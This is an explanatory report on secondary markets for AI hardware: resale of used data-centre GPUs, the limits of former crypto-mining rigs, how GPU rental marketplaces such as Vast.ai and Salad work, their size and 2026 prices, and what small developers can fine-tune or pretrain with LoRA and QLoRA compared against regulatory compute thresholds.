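Compute Exchange, which already matched buyers and sellers of reserved GPU time, opened a market for used H100s and A100s on 17 July 2026. A buyer submits a request, and the company finds "qualified suppliers" and helps with sourcing, shipping and the transaction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026). At the launch the company reported requests for hundreds to tens of thousands of GPUs, so a hobbyist who wants one card is not its typical customer.

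Li told SiliconANGLE that limited inventory had kept the company from filling more than about 40% of the volume customers requested (*Compute Exchange adds GPU inventory manager to simplify AI infrastructure purchases*, 2026). That figure covers rentals as well as hardware.

Compute Exchange checks the identity and business of its providers. For installed systems, it can also verify chip identifiers, configurations, network health and signs of heat damage. These checks protect buyers from fraud and worn-out equipment. Neither SiliconANGLE article mentions checks on buyers' identities or what they want the chips for. The company may well screen buyers without advertising it, since a seller of thousands of H100s has its own reasons to know where they go.

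Some competitors advertise checks on both buyers and sellers. In a press release carried by Fortune (2026), Nodestream says it vets every supplier and buyer, and Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware* promises "verified counterparties". These phrases do not show whether a check covers the buyer's ownership and purpose or only its ability to pay, but they suggest that identity checks are commercially acceptable in sales of this size.

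### What a mining machine lacks

Until September 2022, people could earn the cryptocurrency Ethereum by running GPUs. These miners competed to find a number that, when combined with a block of transactions, gave a result below a set threshold. Each guess required 64 reads from a dataset of several gigabytes, so the GPU had to hold that dataset in its VRAM and read it quickly. Ethereum then began choosing who adds each block based on the coins they have deposited, which immediately ended GPU mining of Ethereum.

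The network was making roughly 900 trillion guesses per second shortly before the switch. A typical gaming card of the time made about 60 million, so the total equalled about 15 million cards. The true number was lower because some miners used specialised machines. Other coins were too small to keep that many cards profitable, and many owners sold their cards to gamers.

A mining rig typically has six to twelve cards on one cheap motherboard. Each card works alone and needs almost no data from outside, so miners saved money on everything around the cards. The problems appear as soon as someone tries to use the rig for training:

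- **Loading the model.** A rig often has only 4 to 8 gigabytes of ordinary memory, so it cannot even hold the 14-gigabyte file of the 7-billion-parameter model before passing it to the GPUs.
- **Feeding the GPUs.** The processor has to prepare training examples and issue instructions to every card. A basic two-core processor is enough for mining but can leave several GPUs waiting.
- **Holding the training data.** Many mining cards have 8 to 12 gigabytes of VRAM. Fourteen 8-gigabyte cards would have to share the 112 gigabytes that training this model requires.
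- **Exchanging adjustments.** Miners often connect each card through a single data lane, which carries about 1 gigabyte per second. Sending 14 gigabytes takes 14 seconds, compared with 0.2 seconds between modern gaming cards in full slots.
- **Working with other machines.** A mining site needs only an ordinary internet connection. At 1 gigabit per second, the same exchange between two rigs takes almost two minutes.

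An owner can fix most of this by replacing the motherboard, processor, memory and network card, and by putting fewer GPUs in each machine. The owner then keeps only the cards, the power supplies and the building. The refit can make sense for 24-gigabyte cards such as the RTX 3090, but it hardly makes sense for 8-gigabyte ones. Without a refit, rigs are more useful for small jobs that fit on one card.

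CoreWeave is the best-known miner to have moved into AI. It started in 2017 as Atlantic Crypto, mined Ethereum, and changed its name in 2019 as it began renting GPUs to other companies. It did not build its AI business on old mining cards. In 2023 it borrowed $2.3 billion against a fleet of H100s, which reached customers only after Ethereum mining had ended. From mining, it kept its experience with running thousands of GPUs and finding cheap power for them. Its revenue reached $4.65 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Cape Fear Advisors. Bitcoin miners such as IREN have similarly kept their sites and power connections and bought new GPUs.

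Mining cards can be very poorly suited to AI work, as Nvidia's CMP 170HX shows. It has the same core design as the A100 and almost as much memory bandwidth as the 40-gigabyte version, and it sold for about $4,000 to $5,000 in 2021. But Nvidia built it only for mining, with 8 gigabytes of VRAM and a data link of about 1 gigabyte per second, and slowed the combined multiply-and-add operation that AI software relies on.

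In *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications*, Xing (2025) tested software that does the multiplication and addition separately. The card's 32-bit speed rose more than 15-fold, and some language models ran more than three times faster. But software can't add memory or widen the link, so the card is still suited to running small models rather than training large ones.

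Xing estimates that Nvidia sold 12,000 to 37,000 of these cards in its 2022 financial year, and 460,000 to 640,000 mining cards of all types. The true totals are probably higher, as Xing acknowledges, because the method divides Nvidia's mining revenue by market prices, and Nvidia would have received less than the market price for each card.

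## How do GPU rental marketplaces work, and how large are they?

On a GPU rental marketplace, the host supplies the machine, electricity and internet connection, while the marketplace finds customers, starts their software and collects their payments. Vast.ai, for example, is open to almost any owner of suitable hardware and publishes detailed instructions for hosts and customers.

### One rental, step by step

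A new host on Vast.ai opens an account, completes an identity check, signs a hosting agreement and installs the company's software, according to *Turn Idle GPUs Into Revenue*. The host then sets an hourly price and an end date for the machine's availability. A host with eight GPUs can rent them all to one customer or divide them among several.

Vast.ai tests each machine's speed on typical AI work and scores its reliability based on its record of staying online. A new machine's score starts at 60% and usually reaches 90% within a few days. The best machines earn a "verified" label, which describes the hardware, not its owner or the customer. According to *Understanding Verification*, a machine's chances of earning the label depend on its reliability, hardware and software, test speed, and customer demand for its type of GPU. Vast.ai typically favours machines that are online at least 99.99%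 of the time, which allows less than an hour of downtime a year. A machine with eight RTX 5090s also has a much better chance than a machine with one.

These rules exclude many gaming computers and mining rigs. A machine fails verification if its owner also uses it for games or mining, and it must have at least 95% as much system RAM as total VRAM. A machine with eight RTX 3090s would need about 182 gigabytes of RAM, while a typical mining rig has 4 to 8 gigabytes.

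The customer searches by GPU, memory, price and location, then picks an offer. The host's machine downloads a container (a package that holds a program and the other software it needs) and runs it separately from other customers' containers. The customer controls it over an encrypted connection. The rental's price and end date stay fixed even if the host later changes the offer. Customers can pay less for an interruptible rental, in which the highest bidder's container runs and the others wait.

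Customers pay in advance. Vast.ai's *Billing* page lists card payments through the payment company Stripe and cryptocurrency payments through two other processors. Vast.ai schedules a customer's data for deletion once their prepaid credit runs out.

Marketplaces split the payment in different ways. Vast.ai used to deduct a fee from the host's earnings, but in its *June 2024 Product Update* (2024) it announced that hosts would receive their full asking price. It now adds its own charge to that price. QuickPod deducts 10% or 20% of the host's earnings, according to its *Payouts & Taxes*. Clore.ai, which has its own cryptocurrency, charges each side 5% on an ordinary rental, according to its *Host Fee Guide*. If the host asks for $1, the customer pays $1.05 and the host receives 95 cents. Hosts pay a lower fee if they hold enough of the company's currency, and an extra 15% when customers pay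 in a different one.

### What can each party see?

The three parties to a rental see different parts of it.

| Party | Normally sees | Normally does not see |
|---|---|---|
| Host | GPU use, power, network traffic; often the container's files | The customer's name and payment details |
| Platform | Account and payment records, type and number of GPUs, hours, the container the customer chose | What the program does, unless staff look inside the container |
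| Payment processor | The payer's account, the amount and the date | Which GPUs the customer rented and why |

The host has the least information about the customer, because Vast.ai handles the billing and has no established way for hosts to message customers. But the host has the closest view of the work, and can tell from the power draw and network traffic whether the GPUs are busy and how much data moves in and out.

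The platform can estimate how much computing a customer has done. If a customer rents eight H100s for 30 days, the platform records 5,760 GPU-hours, enough for about 6 × 10^21 FLOP at 30% of peak speed. But it cannot tell from those records whether the customer trained a model, ran an existing one or rendered a film. To find out, it would have to inspect the customer's software, which many businesses would not accept. Runpod, a marketplace that mixes data-centre and community machines, tells customers that it does not actively monitor workloads in its data-centre service.

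Customers often know little about the host. When Nanos, Nishball and Patel tested Vast.ai for SemiAnalysis (*Vast.ai*), they rented a machine in Czechia and could only guess from its internet address which company ran it. SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0* reports a similar problem at Runpod, where several customers told reviewers they wasted time starting and stopping rentals because getting a good machine felt like spinning a roulette wheel.

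### Four kinds of marketplace

Vast.ai is an open marketplace whose hosts range from individuals with one computer to professional data centres. Customers who want more security can limit their search to vetted data centres that hold a recognised security certificate.

Runpod's Secure Cloud machines are in professional data centres, while its Community Cloud connects customers to individual providers. Community Cloud no longer accepts new hosts, according to Runpod's *Community Cloud host program*, so someone with a spare gaming card can't join. Customers can still rent from existing hosts, who must all pass an identity check.

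Salad uses gaming PCs while their owners are away. An owner installs an app, and Salad pays for the computing time with a balance that the owner can exchange for cash, games or gift cards. Customers choose a class of GPU, not a particular machine. When an owner comes back and the machine becomes unavailable, Salad moves the work to another machine with the same class of GPU. The company now also rents out professional GPUs under contract.

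Akash and io.net are token-based networks, which use a cryptocurrency to pay hosts and coordinate the market. On Akash, a customer describes the hardware a job needs, hosts bid for the job, and a blockchain records the agreement and releases the payment as the rental runs. The machines are often the same kinds that other marketplaces offer. Some networks also use other networks' GPUs. The image-generation service Sogni has its own token but used Salad's GPUs to grow, as Salad's co-founder Miles describes in *How Sogni Leveraged Salad's Distributed GPU Network to Scale*.

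### How many GPUs do they have?

Marketplaces publish large GPU counts that measure different things. A count may include every GPU that has ever joined, or only those that are online, available to rent, or rented by a paying customer. Only the counts of available and rented GPUs show how much computing a marketplace can provide or is providing.

The size of Salad's network depends heavily on what is counted. Trend Hunter's *Salad.com Turned 400 Million Idle Gaming PCs Into an AI Cloud* (2026) put it at over 60,000 daily active GPUs, citing Forbes. Salad's website gives more than 16,000, and another Salad page more than 11,000. The higher figure may be out of date or use a different definition of "active", so the company's own counts are a safer basis for an estimate. Salad also advertises that more than 450,000 GPUs have contributed since 2018, but fewer than 4% of those are active on a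 given day.

A marketplace can also list many GPUs that nobody can rent. GPU.net advertised 121,000 GPUs from 42 providers when Nanos and colleagues tried to book some (*GPU.net*). Every attempt to rent the faster version of the H100 or its successor, the H200, ended in an error, but they rented a slower H100 and two L40S cards.

Vast.ai, which gives the most complete figures, had nearly 20,000 GPUs on 5,000 machines from more than 1,000 hosts in March 2026, according to its *Vast.ai Named Among Fastest Growing Vendors by Ramp and Brex* (2026). The number of GPUs had grown 48% in a year. The average of about 20 GPUs per host suggests that small businesses and data centres supply much of the hardware, even if many hosts have only a card or two.

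| Platform | Published count | What it counts | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vast.ai | Nearly 20,000 | GPUs on the marketplace | 3,000–10,000 |
| Salad | 11,000–16,000 | GPUs active each day | 550–2,700 |
| Runpod | "Thousands" | Not defined | Too vague to convert |
| GPU.net | 121,000 | GPUs advertised from other providers | Too doubtful to convert |

The last column depends on assumptions about the mix of GPUs. Vast.ai has everything from old gaming cards to the B200, so its range is based on an average of 0.15 to 0.5 H100-equivalents per GPU. Salad's cards start at the RTX 3060, and its range is based on 0.05 to 0.17. The upper figure assumes that every card is an RTX 4090. If Salad did have 60,000 active GPUs, the same assumptions would give 3,000 to 10,200 H100-equivalents.

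Vast.ai and Salad together therefore have roughly 3,500 to 13,000 H100-equivalents. On peak speed alone, that is about one to three times the 4,300 H100s that could reach the EU's 10^25 threshold in three months. Their combined capacity is less than 0.05% of the world's AI computing power, which by the earlier estimate would exceed 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026.

The sector is larger than these two companies, but adding up the GPUs on every marketplace would count some twice. For example, Sogni uses Salad, and a host can advertise the same idle machine on several marketplaces. Even a deliberately high guess of 100,000 H100-equivalents for all such marketplaces would be about 0.25% of the world total.

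It is harder to tell how many of these GPUs are rented. Runpod does not publish this figure, but a rough estimate for Vast.ai is possible because the company reported that its monthly revenue had just passed $1 million. Assuming an average price of 50 cents an hour, that would pay for about 2,700 GPUs running all month, or one in seven of those on the marketplace. If Vast.ai counts only its own share of each payment as revenue, the true number would be several times higher.

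The same announcement reported more than 14,000 paying customers a month. Revenue therefore averaged about $70 per customer per month, enough to rent one gaming card for a few days. A few customers may spend far more, but most are probably running small jobs.

### What does a GPU cost to rent?

Runpod's list prices rose sharply in the second half of 2026. The table's November prices come from Runpod's *GPU Cloud Pricing*. Two competitors recorded the earlier prices, Hivenet in August and Vast.ai in July, in *How Much Does It Cost to Rent a GPU in the Cloud?* (2026).

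| GPU | July or August | Late November | Community Cloud, from | November price per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090, 24 GB | $0.74 | $0.89 | Not given | $5.30 |
| RTX 5090, 32 GB | Not given | $1.39 | Not given | $6.60 |
| A100 card, 80 GB | $1.39 | $2.09 | $1.19 | $6.60 |
| H100 module, 80 GB | $2.99 | $4.39 | $2.69 | $4.40 |

Rental prices are in dollars per hour. Gaming cards rent for less per hour than an H100, but the H100 costs less for the same amount of arithmetic when both run at peak speed. A gaming card makes sense when the job fits on it or would leave an H100 partly idle. Renting suits occasional users, because a rented RTX 5090 would have to run continuously for about five months before the bill reached the card's $5,000 purchase price.

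Open marketplaces can be much cheaper, but their prices are less stable. In mid-November the cheapest A100 on Vast.ai cost $0.53 an hour, about twice as much as a week earlier, according to overfeed.news' *GPU rental prices*. Some GPU models have only a few offers, so one host can shift a model's market price by leaving or changing their own price.

### The 2026 squeeze

Most of the money in GPU rental is in contracts lasting several months or years, and these are where prices rise first when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis recorded the price of one-year H100 contracts rising from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. It attributed the increase mainly to demand for AI agents, image and video generation, and open-weight models. It also found that higher memory prices had made servers more expensive, which led some cloud companies to delay new servers.

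Customers who needed GPUs at short notice had the most trouble. SemiAnalysis asked providers for 64 H100s or H200s and found that half of the providers were sold out. Some existing customers divided their clusters and sublet the parts. SemiAnalysis sells price data and helps arrange rentals, so it benefits from interest in the market. However, its account fits the higher prices other sources recorded later.

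List prices did not reflect the early part of the shortage. SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* shows on-demand H100s as sold out from February to April, yet its combined index, which gives extra weight to hyperscalers, stayed near $2.80 between January and March. Providers usually keep on-demand prices fixed for long periods and let availability change instead, so a customer could find an affordable price for a GPU that was sold out.

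On-demand prices caught up later in the year. On the trading platform Ornn, the H100 reached $3.28 an hour in early September, up 22% from a month before (정, *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 2026). The cloud company Nebius raised on-demand prices for four Nvidia GPUs by 17% to 21% from 1 October (Scott, *Nebius (NASDAQ: NBIS) Hikes AI Compute Prices By Up To 21%*, 2026). By mid-October, the median advertised H100 price was $3.53 an hour, but an index of neocloud transactions was at $2.74 (EconoTimes, *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour*, 2026). Customers who could negotiate were apparently paying much less than the advertised rate.

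The shortage then began to ease for some customers. In late November, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a surplus that had built up within weeks. On 3 December, the price tracker *Cloud GPU Rental Live $/GB VRAM-hr & $/GPU-hr Index* showed 24 of its 82 listings at least 20% below their own 90-day median.

Elon Musk, whose companies run very large GPU clusters, said in early December that rents were falling for clusters of fewer than 5,000 GPUs without high-speed links, but that customers who wanted at least 1,024 GPUs could not find enough even at higher prices (EconoTimes' *Musk Says Large, High-Speed GPU Cluster Rents Rise*, 2026). If Musk is right, the fall mostly helps small developers, who seldom need fast links between thousands of GPUs. Runpod's late-November prices had not yet fallen, as one would expect if list prices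 lag behind the market.

### Limits for training

Rented machines can stop in the middle of a job. A customer with an interruptible rental may lose the GPU to a higher bidder, and any host can lose power or its internet connection. Developers protect themselves by regularly saving the state of the training run. For the 7-billion-parameter model, a full save is about 100 gigabytes. Copying it to another location takes about 13 minutes at 1 gigabit per second and more than two hours at 100 megabits per second.

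The risk of interruption grows with the number of machines a job needs. If each machine has a 99% chance of getting through a day without a fault, and faults are independent, a job that needs 50 machines at once would run uninterrupted on only about 60 days out of 100, compared with 99 for a job on one machine.

The ordinary internet connections between hosts are also too slow for the usual ways of training one model across several machines. Salad advises against using its network for training that needs direct links between GPUs. The network works better for many small, separate jobs, such as training add-ons for image models. The image-sharing site Civitai trains more than 15,000 of these add-ons on it each month.

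Customers who need linked GPUs can rent them in one data centre. Vast.ai arranges clusters on request, and Runpod rents out clusters of up to 64 GPUs without a long-term commitment. Under the earlier assumptions, a run of 10^23 FLOP, the EU's lower threshold, would take 64 H100s about two months. At Runpod's cluster price of $4.79 per H100-hour, it would cost about $450,000. A small company with investors could afford this, but few hobbyists could.

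A dishonest host could also read or copy the customer's data. Containers protect customers from each other, but they run on an operating system that the host usually controls fully. Vast.ai's *Security FAQ* says that security varies widely between hosts. It recommends certified data centres for sensitive work and advises customers to encrypt stored data. Encryption does not fully protect the data, because an ordinary GPU has to work on the unencrypted version.

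Salad puts each container inside a virtual machine, which isolates it better from the owner's computer. If Salad's software detects an attempt to break in, it destroys the container and bans the machine. Nanos and colleagues, in *Salad Cloud*, welcomed the company's security certification but rated the service "Underperforming". Other marketplaces rely partly on contracts. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* forbids hosts from disclosing customer data and makes them liable for any resulting losses, although a customer may never find out that a host has copied a file.

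Some data-centre GPUs, including the H100, can encrypt data so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Gaming cards lack this feature. A hospital fine-tuning a model on patient records therefore has good reason to avoid a stranger's gaming PC, while a student working with public data risks much less.

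## What can a small developer train or fine-tune on this hardware?

A single RTX 4090 can fine-tune Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, in about a day. Training it from scratch on the same card would take about 400 years. Small developers therefore usually start from a model that a large company has trained, and what they can build depends mostly on how good that model is.

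### How much computing does a job need?

The rule of thumb given earlier, training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens, comes from counting the operations a GPU performs for each token. To make a prediction, the GPU multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running sum, which is two operations. It then works backwards from the error, using one multiplication and one addition per parameter to pass the error back to the previous layer, and another of each to calculate the parameter's own adjustment. The total is six operations per parameter for each token. *LoRA Without Regret*, a 2025 study of fine-tuning by Thinking Machines Lab, gives the same count. It leaves out the work of comparing tokens with each other, which can be significant for long texts.

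Suppose a developer wants to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model on 100 million tokens, or about 75 million words:

6 × 8 billion × 100 million = 4.8 × 10^18 FLOP

An RTX 4090 peaks at about 165 trillion operations per second. At 35% of that rate, the job takes 23 hours. The 35% is slightly higher than the 30% assumed earlier because a single card never has to wait for others. Renting the card for that long at Runpod's November price would cost about $20. Many fine-tuning jobs are smaller, and one with ten million tokens would take a little over two hours.

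The table extends the calculation to 30 days of continuous running and compares the results with the legal thresholds. It assumes 35% of peak speed for the single card and 30% for the groups.

| Hardware | FLOP in 30 days | Time to reach 10^23 | Time to reach 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One RTX 4090 | 1.5 × 10^20 | 55 years | 5,500 years | 55,000 years |
| Eight RTX 5090s | 1.3 × 10^21 | 6.3 years | 630 years | 6,300 years |
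| Eight H100s | 6.2 × 10^21 | 16 months | 133 years | 1,330 years |

Renting eight H100s for a month would cost about $25,000 and provide only 6% of the EU's lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP.

That is still enough to pretrain a small model. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study found that a fixed amount of computing produces the best model with about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, eight H100s could pretrain a 7-billion-parameter model on 140 billion tokens in a month. But developers now use far more data, because it improves a small model without making it more expensive to run. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, recent models have used about 20 times as much data per parameter as the Chinchilla ratio. With that much data, eight H100s could pretrain a model with about 1.6 billion parameters in a month, and eight RTX 5090s could pretrain one with about 700 million.

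### How does the model fit on one card?

Memory limits training more than speed does. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter: two for the parameter, two for its latest adjustment, four for a more precise copy of the parameter, and eight for two running averages that smooth the adjustments. A model with 8 billion parameters therefore needs 128 gigabytes, or at least six RTX 4090s.

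Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, avoids most of this. It leaves the original parameters fixed and trains a small add-on, called an adapter. The parameters in each layer form large grids of numbers, or matrices. LoRA replaces each matrix W with

W′ = W + γBA

Here γ is a fixed scaling factor, B is a tall, narrow matrix and A is a short, wide one. The product BA has the same shape as W, but A and B together contain far fewer numbers. The width of B is called the adapter's rank. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16, A and B together contain about 131,000, less than 1% as many.

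Only the adapter needs memory for adjustments and running averages. A rank-16 adapter for all the layers of Llama 3.1 8B has about 44 million parameters, based on Thinking Machines Lab's parameter counts. Training it takes about 0.7 gigabytes of memory, on top of 16 gigabytes for the fixed model.

QLoRA, which Dettmers and colleagues introduced in 2023, also shrinks the fixed model by storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 16. Four bits can represent only 16 values, so the software divides the parameters into blocks of 64, scales each block, and rounds each number to the nearest of 16 levels. The levels are closer together near zero, where most parameters lie. During training, the GPU converts the numbers back to 16 bits just before using them. The adapter stays at full precision, and training it can correct some of the rounding errors.

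| Method | Model's parameters | Other training data | Total | Fits on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16 GB | 112 GB | 128 GB | Six RTX 4090s or two H100s |
| LoRA | 16 GB | 0.7 GB | About 17 GB | One RTX 4090, with some room left |
| QLoRA | 4–6 GB | 0.7 GB | 5–7 GB | One RTX 4090, with plenty of room left |

The 4-bit parameters take up closer to 6 gigabytes in practice, because some layers stay at 16 bits. The totals also leave out intermediate results, which take more memory as the training texts get longer.

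Dettmers and colleagues used QLoRA to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model on one 48-gigabyte GPU, a job that would otherwise have taken more than 780 gigabytes of memory. The weights of a 32-billion-parameter model take up about 16 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so a developer could fine-tune it on a 24-gigabyte card if the training texts are short, or on an RTX 5090, which has more memory to spare.

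LoRA also reduces the arithmetic by about a third, because the GPU doesn't calculate adjustments for the fixed parameters. Developers often give up this saving to free more memory, by having their software discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. This brings the total back to about six operations per parameter, so the estimate of about a day on one card is still reasonable.

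### When do adapters match full fine-tuning?

Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, using adapters with ranks from 1 to 512. It tried several learning rates (how far each step moves the parameters) for every combination, because a poorly chosen rate can make either method look bad. The best rate for LoRA was consistently about ten times the best for full fine-tuning.

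LoRA performed as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium-sized sets of instructions and reasoning examples when the adapter covered all the model's layers and was large enough for the data. Many earlier users had adapted only some of the layers.

Earlier research found that neural networks can store about 2 bits per parameter, and memorising text takes at most about 1 bit per token. A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3.1 8B could store about 88 million bits, slightly less than the roughly 100 million bits that memorising the example's 100 million tokens might take. The real requirement is lower, because a useful model learns patterns instead of memorising every word. A developer who needs more capacity can raise the rank to 256. Training an adapter of that size takes about 11 gigabytes of memory, which still fits on an RTX 4090 alongside a 4-bit model.

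Adapters work especially well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and software rewards the attempts that succeed. Thinking Machines Lab found that even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning on mathematics problems. Each attempt provides only about one bit of information: whether the answer was right. In one experiment, the model made 32 attempts at each of about 10,000 problems. These attempts provided at most 320,000 bits, while the smallest adapter had about 3 million parameters.

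Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing for the small amount of information the model learns, because the model has to write every attempt. If each attempt is 1,000 tokens long, an 8-billion-parameter model needs about 2 × 10^19 FLOP to write and learn from 320,000 of them. This would take four days on an RTX 4090 running at 35% of peak speed, and probably longer in practice, because writing text one token at a time uses the card less efficiently.

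Other companies have reported similar results for ordinary fine-tuning. Baseten (2025), which runs AI models for businesses, tested adapters on writing clinical notes. Ranks of 8 and above matched full fine-tuning with up to 30,000 examples, but ranks 1 and 4 fell behind at 30,000. Fireworks AI advises customers to try a different learning rate and a higher rank before switching to full fine-tuning. These companies sell fine-tuning services, so they benefit if customers believe the cheaper method works. But Thinking Machines Lab described its methods in detail, and Hugging Face's *LoRA Without Regret* gives instructions for reproducing the experiments.

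*LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that LoRA and full fine-tuning change a model's matrices in structurally different ways. Two models with the same score on the task they were trained for could therefore still perform differently on other tasks. Researchers also agree that LoRA does worse than full fine-tuning on very large datasets, so it does not make pretraining on a gaming card practical.

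### What have small budgets produced?

Several teams have published cheap training runs since the start of 2025. Researchers at Stanford and other institutions fine-tuned s1, a reasoning model. A team at the University of California, Berkeley, used reinforcement learning to train TinyZero, and a team at the University of Southern California used it to train Tina. The Chinese social media company Weibo trained VibeThinker. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, wrote nanochat, a set of programs for training a small chatbot from scratch.

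| Project | Method | Hardware and cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1, January 2025 | Fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 worked solutions | 16 H100s for 26 minutes; about $30 at late-2026 prices | 59.6% on a science test, up from 47% |
| TinyZero, January 2025 | Reinforcement learning on a 3-billion-parameter model | Data-centre GPUs; under $30 | Learned to solve number puzzles and check its own attempts |
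| Tina, April 2025 | Reinforcement learning with LoRA on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Two L40S GPUs; $9 | 43% on a 2024 mathematics contest |
| VibeThinker, November 2025 | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on a 1.5-billion-parameter model | Data-centre GPUs; about $7,800 | 74% on a 2025 mathematics contest, against 70% for the much larger DeepSeek-R1 |
| nanochat, January 2026 | Pretraining from scratch | Eight H100s for three hours; about $73 | Slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 |

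Most of these projects used data-centre GPUs, but some of the jobs were small enough for gaming cards. Tina's 1.5-billion-parameter model takes up 3 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter. Almost any card can train even smaller models. For example, a developer known as shekswess trained a 135-million-parameter model to hold a conversation, then to reason in steps and finally to prefer better reasoning. Full fine-tuning of that model takes about 2 gigabytes of memory, at 16 bytes per parameter.

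The costs in the table leave out the researchers' time and the failed experiments that usually come before a successful run. The results are also narrow. Mathematics contests and number puzzles suit reinforcement learning because software can check the answers, and a model that does well on them may be poor at most other things.

The nanochat run is the only one in the table that trained a model from scratch. Karpathy estimates that training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost of reaching that level has fallen almost 600-fold. But GPT-2 is far weaker than models anyone can now download for free, so people pretrain models at its level mainly to learn how pretraining works or to test research ideas.

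### Why does the starting model matter more than the compute?

Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 8B on about 15 trillion tokens. By the rule above, that took about 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 150,000 times as much computing as fine-tuning it on 100 million tokens. Developers can download the pretrained model for free and build on it.

Waiting for a newer model can improve test scores more than fine-tuning an existing one. Epoch AI published scores for models small enough to run on a gaming card, using GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions. The s1 team fine-tuned Qwen2.5 32B, a September 2024 model that scored 47%, and raised its score to 59.6% in January 2025. Three months later, Alibaba released Qwen3 32B, which scored 66.8%. By July 2025, a model of the same size from LG AI Research had reached 74%.

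Some of the gains from cheap training may also come from abilities the starting model already had. Alibaba pretrained Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 on data that improves their mathematics, which makes it hard to tell what they learn from reinforcement learning itself. Thinking Machines Lab therefore used a Llama model for its first mathematics experiments. Every project in the table except nanochat started from a Qwen model or a model derived from one.

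Fine-tuning is still useful when a developer needs something the original model doesn't offer, such as a hospital's format for clinical notes or a particular artistic style. It does much less to make a weak model generally capable.

### How far behind are the models that fit?

The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones, which customers can use but not download. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap by finding when a closed model first reached each open model's score on a combined set of tests. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The gap for Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days.

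Models like Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, are far too large for a gaming card. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, as the programmer Simon Willison reported when Moonshot announced it. At 4 bits each, the parameters take up 1,400 gigabytes, about the combined memory of 44 RTX 5090s. A small company could fine-tune an adapter for it on three rented servers with eight H100s each, for a total of about $115 an hour at Runpod's cluster price, but an individual could not do it at home.

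Models that fit on one gaming card have been further behind. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that the best models able to run on an RTX 5090 matched the best closed models of 6 to 12 months earlier, depending on the test. It counted models with up to 40 billion parameters, the largest of which need about 20 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. It warned that the real gap might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to optimise them for particular tests.

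Epoch AI has not listed an update to that comparison, but later scores suggest the gap has not grown. Artificial Analysis' *Sub-32B open weights models now offer GPT-5 level intelligence* (2026) reported in April that Alibaba's Qwen3.5 27B had matched OpenAI's GPT-5 set to medium reasoning. GPT-5 had come out eight months earlier.

By August the gap looked smaller still. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B scores 52 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*, noted that the newest 27-billion-parameter Qwen model scored one point below GLM-5.2, an open-weight model with 753 billion parameters. In June, yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, found that GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.4 from 3.4 months earlier. Together these results put Qwen 3.8 five to six months behind the best closed models. The estimate is rough because GLM-5.2's score differed by two points between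 the two sources.

Small models have probably improved again since then. Two newer ones, Qwen4 35B A3B and Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling 2 Mini, lead Artificial Analysis' *Vergleich kleiner KI-Modelle mit offenen Gewichten (4B-40B)*, a ranking of open-weight models with 4 to 40 billion parameters. *Qwen3.8 27B*, also from Artificial Analysis, now lists Qwen 3.8's Intelligence Index score as only 20, because Artificial Analysis switched to harder tests.

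There are several reasons to think these comparisons flatter the small models:

- **Missing knowledge.** Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual knowledge that deducts points for wrong answers. Qwen3.5 27B scored −42 on it, while GPT-5 at its medium setting scored −10. Smaller models have less room to store facts, and longer reasoning does not make up for this.
- **Public tests.** *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found that open models of all sizes were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests, but 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, and copies of the questions may end up in the training data.
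- **Compression.** At 16 bits, a 27-billion-parameter model takes up 54 gigabytes. A gaming card has to use a compressed version, which may do slightly worse than the published scores.
- **Slow answers.** Qwen 3.8 27B takes about 29 minutes per task on the Intelligence Index, almost twice the median for similar models. Some of its ability comes from writing out long chains of reasoning, which would keep a home computer busy for a long time.

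A gap of several months still leaves small developers with capable models, and it means their abilities rise quickly even on the same hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about sixfold each year. If this continued for two years, 30 days on eight H100s could train a model as capable as one that takes about 2 × 10^23 FLOP today. But the estimate comes from the most advanced models, and small ones may not improve at the same rate.

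### What misuse has this hardware enabled?

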